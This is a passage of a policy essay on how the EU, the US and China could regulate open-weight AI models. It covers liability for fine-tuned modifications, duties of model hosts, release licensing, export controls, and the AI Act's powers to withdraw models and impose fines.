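Howard objected to the bill with the example of Dolphin, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 that someone had fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen 2 called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, whereas Dolphin said China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Under the 25% rule, Alibaba would have been responsible for Dolphin's answers. (The example is hypothetical, because a model with 72 billion parameters would need about 230 trillion training tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.)

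The objection is strong if the developer must answer for whatever a modified copy does, but weaker if the developer only has to take reasonable precautions against changes it can expect. Alibaba couldn't have known what Dolphin would say about Xinjiang, but it could have known that people would remove Qwen's refusals, and it could have removed them itself to see what the model would then do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

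Another weakness of the Californian rule was that someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards has little reason to be careful if only the original developer is responsible for small modifications.

### Dividing the duties

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI discuss three approaches that lawmakers could combine. Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the person who made a dangerous change. But there are thousands of modifiers, many of them small, and some know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. Requiring original developers to guard against modifications would keep the number of regulated companies low, but the authority might be unable to act against a reckless modifier. The third approach is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify the law on compensation without imposing new duties, though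 this may not change much.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the possible duties on original developers are impractical for open models, though some of their examples are much more practical than others.

| Possible duty on the original developer | Whether it could work for an open release |
|---|---|
| Test how modifications could make the model more dangerous | Yes, before release |
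| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Yes, before release |
| Tell modifiers about the model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Forbid dangerous modifications in the licence | Mainly with people who have something to lose |
| Vet people before they can modify the model | Only for those who get it directly from the developer |
| Limit how much fine-tuning people can do | No |
| Watch for dangerous modifications and cut off access | No |

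Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on original developers, and regulate modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm. They suggest that those later rules might cover a modifier only if the law already regulated the original model. The modifier must also have knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or have had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register with an authority, state what it meant to do with the model, and show either that the change didn't raise the risk too far or that it had dealt with the added risk, for example by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

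This test would handle a $50 fine-tune far better than the Commission's, because it depends on what the modifier did to the safeguards. The only evidence an authority needs about the modifier's state of mind is that the modifier knew it was removing safeguards, which is easy to show when the new version has "uncensored" in its name. The authority doesn't need to know what later users want. Registration is the weak point, since a university that removes refusals for research will probably register and someone who uploads models under a pseudonym won't.

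Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add "consequence scanning", a review of the risks that a modification might create or increase. A modification that used little compute could then count as substantial if it was dangerous enough. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Hacker and Holweg call this federated compliance and would simplify it for small companies.

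If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can give it and the modified model the same input to see whether a fault was there from the start. This is one of the few parts of compliance that open release makes easier, because anyone can download the base model and run the comparison. The scheme seems to suit companies that want to avoid doing harm, but it would do little about a modifier who wants a dangerous model and would see the listed risks as useful capabilities.

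Another of their suggestions is harder to defend. They would treat a company as the provider of a general-purpose model if it merely puts its own name on one, such as by offering its staff an open model called "PromptCompany-GPT". The company would not count as the provider if it called the model "UnicornGPT" instead. The Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, but it seems odd that a company's duties should depend on what it calls an internal tool.

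### Modified systems

The Act already has a test for modifications to high-risk systems that depends on their consequences. Anyone who makes a "substantial" modification becomes the system's provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't cover it and it either changes the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for junior shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or retrains the tool every year on recent applications, although either could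 change who gets a job.

The test can also miss changes that matter. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another that relies on this rating to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first system updates it in a way the original assessment allowed for. Nobody has made a substantial modification, but the alarm system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those its developer tested it on, so it may work less well.

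The test compares the modified system with one already assessed for a particular purpose. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. Most open models also lack one, which may be one reason the Commission relied on compute for them.

### What hosts must do and can do

People usually get a modified model from a host such as Hugging Face. Under the model guidelines, a developer who uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so storing a model doesn't make Hugging Face responsible for it as a provider. Meyers and colleagues write that the Act "barely contemplates" hosts, though they think hosts could be pivotal in monitoring risks and sharing information.

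Hosts also come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries. A host isn't liable for illegal material that a user has stored unless it knows about the material and fails to remove it promptly. It must let people report such material, but authorities can't require it to monitor everything it stores. A program that breaks the AI Act's ban on sexual images would presumably count as illegal material. A model that someone has altered to remove its refusals isn't illegal in itself, so a host can normally leave it online.

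A host can still remove a legal model under its own rules. In 2022 someone fine-tuned an open model on posts from 4chan, a forum known for hate speech, and published the result as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but according to Harris people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it was still available elsewhere in late 2023. Removal may be enough to stop casual users, but not someone who is looking for the model.

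Harris would make repositories and cloud companies partly liable for misuse of the models they host, and require them to collect safety documents from developers before hosting a model. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Their proposal suits a cloud company that runs the model, because it can examine hundreds of requests from one account together, and a pattern of requests is much better evidence of intent than a single request. A repository doesn't see requests, but it could reasonably require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the original and say whether they changed its safeguards, so that businesses would at least know what they were downloading.

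### How publishers on Hugging Face refer to the Act

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines what people on Hugging Face write about the Act. It covers the public models, datasets and applications created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The study searched about 4.2 million description pages ("cards"), a million discussions and more than 70 million change notes for several ways of naming the Act. Two people sorted the matches by hand. Many were false, partly because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

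Only 1,394 cards really mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Most were model cards, and 94% of those contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some publishers said they complied without explaining how, and others told users that they were responsible for complying. One publisher argued that its model wasn't general-purpose because its training had used less than 10^23 FLOP, mistaking the Commission's indicator for a threshold in the Act.

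The low count is weak evidence that publishers are breaking the law, although Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap that calls for immediate action. Nearly all modifiers are far below the one-third threshold, many other models aren't general-purpose, and a publisher can meet its duties without naming the Act. The statements that pass responsibility to users are more worrying. A provider can't escape its legal duties by disclaiming them on a model card, and a user who believes the disclaimer still doesn't know how the provider trained the model.

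Users do little to police each other. Only 41 discussions mentioned the Act, and in 15 of them someone alleged a violation. One person started ten of those 15, and other users reported three of the ten as spam. Four of the other five were about licences and copyright.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face should automatically check whether a publisher needs to document its compliance and whether it has done so, much as GitHub warns programmers about insecure components. This could help a small company that has overlooked a duty. But the check would have to rely largely on what publishers say about their own models, including how much compute they used, and someone who uploads a deliberately dangerous model could lie about these details.

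## Official permission before release

A repository that asks uploaders about their models has to trust the answers. A government could instead examine a model itself and forbid its release until it is satisfied. Under such a licensing system, nobody may release a covered model without a public authority's approval, and if the authority doesn't answer, the weights stay private. (A licence in this sense is a permit from the state, unlike the copyright licence that a developer attaches to a model.)

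People often use the word "licensing" for milder measures too. The measures differ most in what happens when the authority objects.

| Measure | What the developer does before release | If the authority objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the authority about the model | The developer may go ahead, unless another rule forbids it |
| Voluntary testing | Lets the authority test the model, if the developer wants to | The developer may go ahead, but may come under informal pressure |
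| Mandatory testing | Submits the model for tests | It depends on the law; if a bad result bars release, the system amounts to licensing |
| Export control | Gets a permit before sending a controlled item abroad | The developer may not export the item, but can normally supply people at home |
| Licensing | Gets approval for the release itself | The developer may not release the model to anyone |

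Licensing appeals to people who worry about open release because the authority decides while the developer still controls the weights. The authority doesn't have to identify which downloaders are dangerous, because it can still keep the model from all of them. Licensing also offers an answer to the sceptic's claim that every duty on a developer is either arbitrary or a ban, because an authority can apply published criteria and approve most models.

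A licensing authority won't know much more about a model than its developer does, since both rely on the same kinds of test, but the authority doesn't profit from the release. OpenAI judged its own model when it tested gpt-oss. Under a licensing system, the authority would make that judgment instead.

### The proposals of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included academics and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons for special rules on the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models spread quickly once released.

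The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. One option was to require a licence to deploy a model, or even to develop one. Another was to give a supervisor the power to find and punish violations. The paper treated the choice as difficult and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

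The rules would have applied to models that could have dangerous abilities, including those that turned out not to, because developers have to take many of the precautions before anyone knows whether a model has them. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition of such models was too imprecise for a statute. The EU, California and New York have since adopted versions of the standards and reporting requirements, but not licensing, and have used training compute to make the definition precise.

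### What a refusal costs

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, examined when the benefits of restricting an AI ability outweigh the drawbacks. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means to do harm, the misuse harms people, and society responds. Governments can intervene at each stage. For instance, a toxin designed by AI is harmless until somebody makes it, and much of existing chemical weapons control works by restricting the ingredients.

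Restricting the model itself affects everyone who uses it, a drawback that Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They give the minor example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which did not generate a requested image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They conclude that restrictions on a model's abilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted.

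An authority deciding on an open release can ask for filtered training data or a delay, but it cannot choose who gets the model once it is released. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can block one kind of request or one customer. Refusing an open release therefore also keeps the model from legitimate users. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists some of the legitimate work that depends on open models, including the analysis of sensitive data and authorised security testing.

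One can turn this into a decision rule. The authority should refuse a release if

s × (p₁ − p₀) × D > l × B

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a serious attack with the tools people already have, p₁ is the chance after the release, and D is the damage such an attack would do. B is the yearly benefit of the release beyond what existing models provide. A refusal would prevent a share s of the added harm and destroy a share l of the benefit.

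Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of an attack that does €20 billion of damage is 2% a year without the model and 5% with it. The release therefore adds 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million, to the expected harm each year. Counting the whole 5% would give €1 billion and overstate the effect by two-thirds. The benefits of release are worth €400 million a year. If a refusal would prevent all the added harm and eliminate all the benefits, the authority should refuse, because the added harm is greater than the benefits.

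Now suppose a foreign developer has put an equally capable model online. Attackers download that one instead, while many hospitals and banks avoid it on their lawyers' advice. If refusing permission would prevent only 20% of the added harm (€120 million) but destroy 60% of the benefits (€240 million), the authority should approve the release.

The first result depends on whether the added risk is above or below the break-even of two percentage points, and no current test of a model is that precise. The value of better evidence can still be estimated. If the added risk is equally likely to be one point or five, the average is three, so an authority that had to decide at once would refuse. If further tests could show which figure was right, it could approve the model at one point, for a net gain of €200 million a year, and refuse only at five. The authority can reverse a mistaken refusal but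 not a mistaken approval of open weights, so it has good reason to wait when better evidence is coming.

The rule leaves out things that are hard to price, such as privacy. It also assumes an impartial authority. In practice, licensing authorities will tend to be too cautious, because officials will face an inquiry if they approve a model that helps someone attack a hospital, but not if they refuse one that would have led to useful programs.

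### Buytaert's two questions

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, proposes a much higher bar in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would normally allow publication and place duties on whoever controls each later decision. Before blocking a release, a government should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
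2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or another download site?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud and abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert once wanted something like America's Food and Drug Administration for software. He changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. The AI Act has the same difficulty with intended purpose. He now prefers rules like those for driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

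His first question corresponds to the added harm in the rule, and his second to the share of that harm that a refusal would prevent. He doesn't ask the government to add up the benefits, because he presumes they are large enough to justify release despite any harm short of catastrophe. This seems reasonable for most models. The demand for clear evidence is the weak point, since a government won't have any unless somebody has tested what the worst user could do with the model before its release. Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing but doesn't say how a government would check their work.

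Any single country will also find it hard to answer yes to the second question while the leading open models come from several countries. Answering yes is easiest when the model is well ahead of any other that people can download. Blocking its release for six months would then give hospitals that long to fix their software, even if a foreign developer eventually caught up.

### The American measures of June 2026

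The United States came close to licensing without passing a law on it when President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

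The scheme is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Early access for trusted partners could suit an open release quite well, because defenders could use the model before attackers had it. But the tests cover only hacking, so the scheme would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

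Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing a mandatory requirement. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order followed a dispute about a security vulnerability, which Anthropic considered less serious than the White House did, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

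The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

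An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that, in its letter to Anthropic, the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted all foreign nationals. The department also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule depends on how someone will use an item, but the department applied it as if the models' abilities were enough to trigger it.

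Several commentators concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in June, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. An article in Just Security, an American journal of law and national security, argued that the president couldn't have created a permit system by order without an existing or new statute.

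This is the worst kind of licensing, because a developer can't meet criteria it isn't allowed to read. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the shutdown "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and suggests that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but probably not remove it.

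The shutdown was possible only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights on the day of release, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic's own service but not the use of copies that others had downloaded. An authority that wants to stop an open model from being used has to act before its release.

### Chinese models and the letter of 24 July

In July attention turned to open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of building on stolen American work. According to Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), he threatened sanctions, additions to the US trade blacklist and a requirement that American companies disclose their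 use of Chinese models. Some officials reportedly considered banning such use.

The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations eventually signed. Reports differ about whether OpenAI signed it, because the list grew after publication. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that day that the 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature a day later, and Google joined the same weekend. Microsoft's later list includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

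The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, for these reasons:

- Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- Many outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
- Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and a few closed providers would be single points of failure for everyone who depends on them.
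- Open models let a start-up or hospital use a cheap model where it doesn't need an expensive one, and keep control of its data.

They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and ask for narrow remedies where someone does it unlawfully.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on business use of Chinese models would miss the people likely to do harm, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". In terms of the decision rule, such a ban would remove much of the benefit and prevent almost none of the added harm.

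Amodei disagreed with the signatories' view that openness helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. Which side is right probably depends on the field. An open model did help Hugging Face's staff after the break-in in July, but there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect a population from a new virus.

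The comparison with open-source software also has limits. According to a Huxiu article, a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read weights this way. Outsiders can test an open model thoroughly, which is valuable, but finding no problems in testing is weaker evidence than reading and understanding code.

The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for a closed model, but for open weights, protections that wait for demonstrated harm would come too late. The Tech Policy Press article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts the letter's case against a ban but denies that this should exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

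Amodei's alternative is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Axios reports that Anthropic has also proposed a regulator, modelled on America's aviation authority, to screen advanced models before release. That would be licensing if the regulator could block a release. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks even China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because it has the same interest in doing so.

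Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and a crackdown on those models would help Anthropic, as White House adviser David Sacks suggested when he questioned its motives. These financial interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show who is right.

### Congress and the First Amendment

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Publishing weights gives outsiders access to a model, so it would probably count as deployment. The bill would not make release depend on a good result, which puts it between mandatory testing and licensing.

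An earlier Hawley bill, from January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, regardless of what the technology can do. An American who downloaded a harmless Chinese translation model might break such a law, which would not apply to dangerous American models.

Courts could also strike down a statute that required a licence for open releases. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One obstacle is the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before putting encryption code online. An appeals court sided with him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use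 source code to exchange ideas. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before a final decision.

The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody reads them to learn what the developer thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly and, to stop a film, to go to court and prove its case. An AI authority bound by the same rules couldn't block a model by not answering.

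### Export control when nobody knows the end use

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). In applying these controls, officials have spent decades on the same problem that open models raise. For example, a vacuum pump can serve a dairy or a uranium plant, and its manufacturer often can't tell which use a buyer intends.

The EU's answer is in Regulation 2021/821, its law on dual-use items, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a permit for items on a long list. The regulation also has a "catch-all" for items that aren't listed, which works in stages:

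1. If an authority informs the exporter that an item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses, the exporter needs a permit.
2. If the exporter itself is aware of such an intention, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a permit.
3. A member state may extend the duty to exporters who merely have grounds for suspicion.

Exporters have to notice warning signs, such as a dairy ordering pumps far too powerful for milk or wanting them delivered to a military base, but they don't have to know what the customer intends.

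The publisher of open weights has no customer to observe, because it doesn't take orders or deliver to particular addresses. It knows that a few of a million downloaders will be dangerous, but the awareness that the regulation means concerns the intended use of the item being exported, and this general knowledge probably doesn't qualify. If it did, the maker of any useful tool would need a permit. Duties that depend on knowledge or suspicion therefore do very little to control an open release.

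The authority's power to inform the exporter is more promising, because the authority supplies the knowledge itself. The US Commerce Department used an American version of this power against Anthropic. An authority that learned of a planned open release could in principle notify the developer beforehand. Under the EU regulation, exporting includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU, so a permit requirement would cover most uploads to a public repository and work much like a release licence.

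Exemptions for published technology make it hard to use export controls to require permission before release. The EU's control list excludes software in the "public domain", which it defines as software available without restrictions on further dissemination, other than copyright. American rules have a similar exemption for published software. These exemptions protect scientists, who might otherwise need a permit to post a paper. For model weights they are circular, because a developer escapes the control by releasing the weights openly, which is what worries the authorities. It is also unclear whether the EU exemption extends to the catch-all control, which covers unlisted items.

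A model released for download under an MIT licence fits export law's definition of public-domain software well, but a research-only model whose licence forbids redistribution doesn't. A developer who restricts redistribution as a precaution could therefore have more trouble with export law than one who doesn't.

Lawmakers could narrow the exemptions. The United States still controls some files even after they are published online, including certain encryption software and files that a machine can use to make a gun. But its first export rule for model weights, written in January 2025 and not currently enforced, deliberately left out published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says they were excluded because weights cannot be contained after publication. That explains why controlling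 later copies would fail, but it is a poor reason not to control the first upload.

Removing the exemption for all models would have serious drawbacks. One article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access, and that export rules would still do little about domestic misuse. Another article there predicts that shutting down American open releases would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China. Both objections are much stronger against a rule for every open model than against a rule for only the few that fail a worst-case test. For models already in circulation, Khawam thinks export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Amodei's preferred chokepoint is advanced chips, which can't be copied the way model files can.

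### China's rules on release

China has the most experience with requiring official clearance for AI products. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot can't launch widely until the authorities accept the filing. The James Madison Institute describes this as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say.

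The system covers services much more clearly than it covers model weights. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and a developer that only posts weights for download could argue that it offers no service. A company that builds a Chinese chatbot on those weights would need the clearance. This helps explain how China can have such strict rules on chatbots and also be home to most leading open models.

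These checks also have a different main concern. A Chinese reviewer who asks a chatbot about forbidden political subjects learns how the finished service answers, but not what a foreign hacker could do with the weights after removing the model's refusals.

The clearest recent limit on open release in China is a company policy. DeepSeek now requires its own ethics committee to approve the release of its most capable models' weights. This resembles licensing, but it applies only to DeepSeek, which can change the policy at any time.

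### Whether the AI Act requires approval

The AI Act doesn't require official approval before the release of any general-purpose model, however capable. A provider must notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold, but the provider judges whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission can restrict a model already on the market, but it has no general power to make a provider wait for permission.

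The Act requires something close to approval for some other AI systems and uses. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an independent body before they go on sale, for example when software is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment. Police who want to use live face recognition in public generally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In both cases, whoever decides knows what the system is for, and in the police case they also know who will use it. Nobody could approve a file of weights on that basis. A European licensing system for open models would therefore have to judge them by their abilities, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act to create it.

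## Recall, fines and compensation once the weights are public

The AI Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the Commission usually has to deal with a dangerous model after its release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order changes and impose fines, but if the model is open, other people already have copies by the time the Commission acts.

People mean at least three different things when they talk about taking a model off the market.

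| Aim | Who has to act | Prospects once thousands of people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop official distribution | The developer and the main repositories | Good, though other people can re-upload the files |
| Stop commercial use in the EU | Businesses that run the model or build products on it | Fair, because businesses have addresses and something to lose, but an authority first has to find out what they run |
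| Stop all use | Everyone who has a copy | Practically none, because nobody knows who they all are |

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching more customers, and recalling it as trying to get it back from the businesses using it or to disable it. A car maker can recall faulty brakes because registration records identify the owners. Nobody keeps such records of who has a model's weights, and the Act uses the word "recall" for models without explaining what it would involve.

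### What each power achieves

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on models among them. This power works almost as well against an open developer as against a closed one, because publishing the weights doesn't publish the developer's records. The developer may be the only one who knows what its worst-case tests found, or whether it keeps a more dangerous version. But an open developer can't hand over records of how other people use the model, because it has none.

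Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Access was an obstacle with closed models. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model before August and said it would secure access, if needed, once the new powers began.

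The Commission can evaluate an open model by downloading its weights. At one byte each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $70 an hour, and the extra memory needed to run the model adds to that. An evaluation can show hospitals and banks what to defend against and give the Commission evidence for a decision against a developer that refuses to talk, though it can't make the existing copies safer.

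Article 93 has the strongest measures. The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

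An order to restrict or withdraw an open model can stop the official downloads and close any service the developer runs. An order to recall it can make the developer publish a warning, contact the businesses it knows about and ask repositories to remove copies, but it can't recover the copies people have already downloaded. A binding commitment may be more useful if it also covers the developer's next model, for example by requiring a six-month delay before those weights are published.

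Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is therefore €15 million. The maximum under the ban on sexual images is more than twice as high. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores an order under Article 93. It has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but users' intentions are irrelevant.

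A fine doesn't remove any copies of the weights. It can make the developer and other developers more careful before their next release, but only if they expect to have to pay.

### A developer that ignores Brussels

Suppose a company in Singapore with a turnover of €40 million trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and uploads the weights to Hugging Face under an MIT licence. The company has not notified the Commission or tested what attackers could do with the model. Within a month, thousands of people have downloaded it, and security researchers report that it is very good at breaking into hospital networks.

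The company is a provider under the Act even though it is in Singapore, and the open-source exemptions don't apply because the model is above the threshold for systemic risk.

The company should therefore have appointed an authorised representative in the EU before the upload. It didn't, which is another breach. A representative keeps the model's documentation, answers the AI Office's questions and must resign if the provider breaks the Act. The Commission can contact the representative, but Article 101 doesn't make the representative pay the provider's fines.

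The AI Office writes to the company in Singapore and gets no reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can then send a second request and fine the company if it still does not reply. Meanwhile, the AI Office can classify the model as a systemic risk even if the company has not notified it, and can download and test the model. If the tests confirm the researchers' findings, the Commission can order the company to withdraw the model and fine it up to €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover.

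Courts in the member states will enforce a Commission fine against assets in the EU, but courts elsewhere generally don't collect another government's penalties, so fines may have little effect on a company based abroad. In 2022, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, €20 million. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and said the earlier fines didn't seem to have changed the company's conduct.

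The Commission has more leverage over a company that wants European customers. If the Singapore company sells access to a hosted version of its model, the Commission can threaten that business. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes the loss of access to the EU market as the alternative to a fine. This threat works best on companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which sell hosted services as well as publishing weights. It has very little effect on a laboratory that wants only prestige or is content with customers at home.

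### Hosts and European businesses

The Commission can next ask the host to remove the model. It can't order Hugging Face to do so under Article 93, which covers providers, but Hugging Face has an office in Paris and comes under the Digital Services Act. A model that the Commission has ordered off the market would probably count as illegal content under that law, so Hugging Face would have good reason to delete the page once notified. A repository in China would have less reason to delete it, and file-sharing networks have no owner whom the Commission could ask.

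A dispute over DeepSeek shows how little such a step may affect the weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on their own computers. This didn't concern the authority, because a copy run that way sends no data to China. But if the authority had been worried about hacking, removing the app would have left the weights, the dangerous part, in circulation.

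Businesses are easier to regulate than private users, but a withdrawal order binds the developer, and nothing in Article 93 forbids a Spanish software company to keep using weights it has already downloaded. National authorities can act if the company's own product breaks the rules for AI systems, but few of those rules apply to an ordinary office assistant.

Other laws and ordinary caution may achieve more. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals, banks and other essential organisations to manage risks in their supply chains. A bank that kept running a model after the Commission had publicly ordered its withdrawal would struggle to justify this to its supervisor, or to its insurer after a cyberattack. This pressure works only if someone knows which models the bank is running.

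The sceptic's fourth premise, that a developer can't control what people do with public weights, is therefore correct about private use but only partly correct about commercial use, because authorities can put pressure on businesses without the developer's help.

### Developers that exclude the EU

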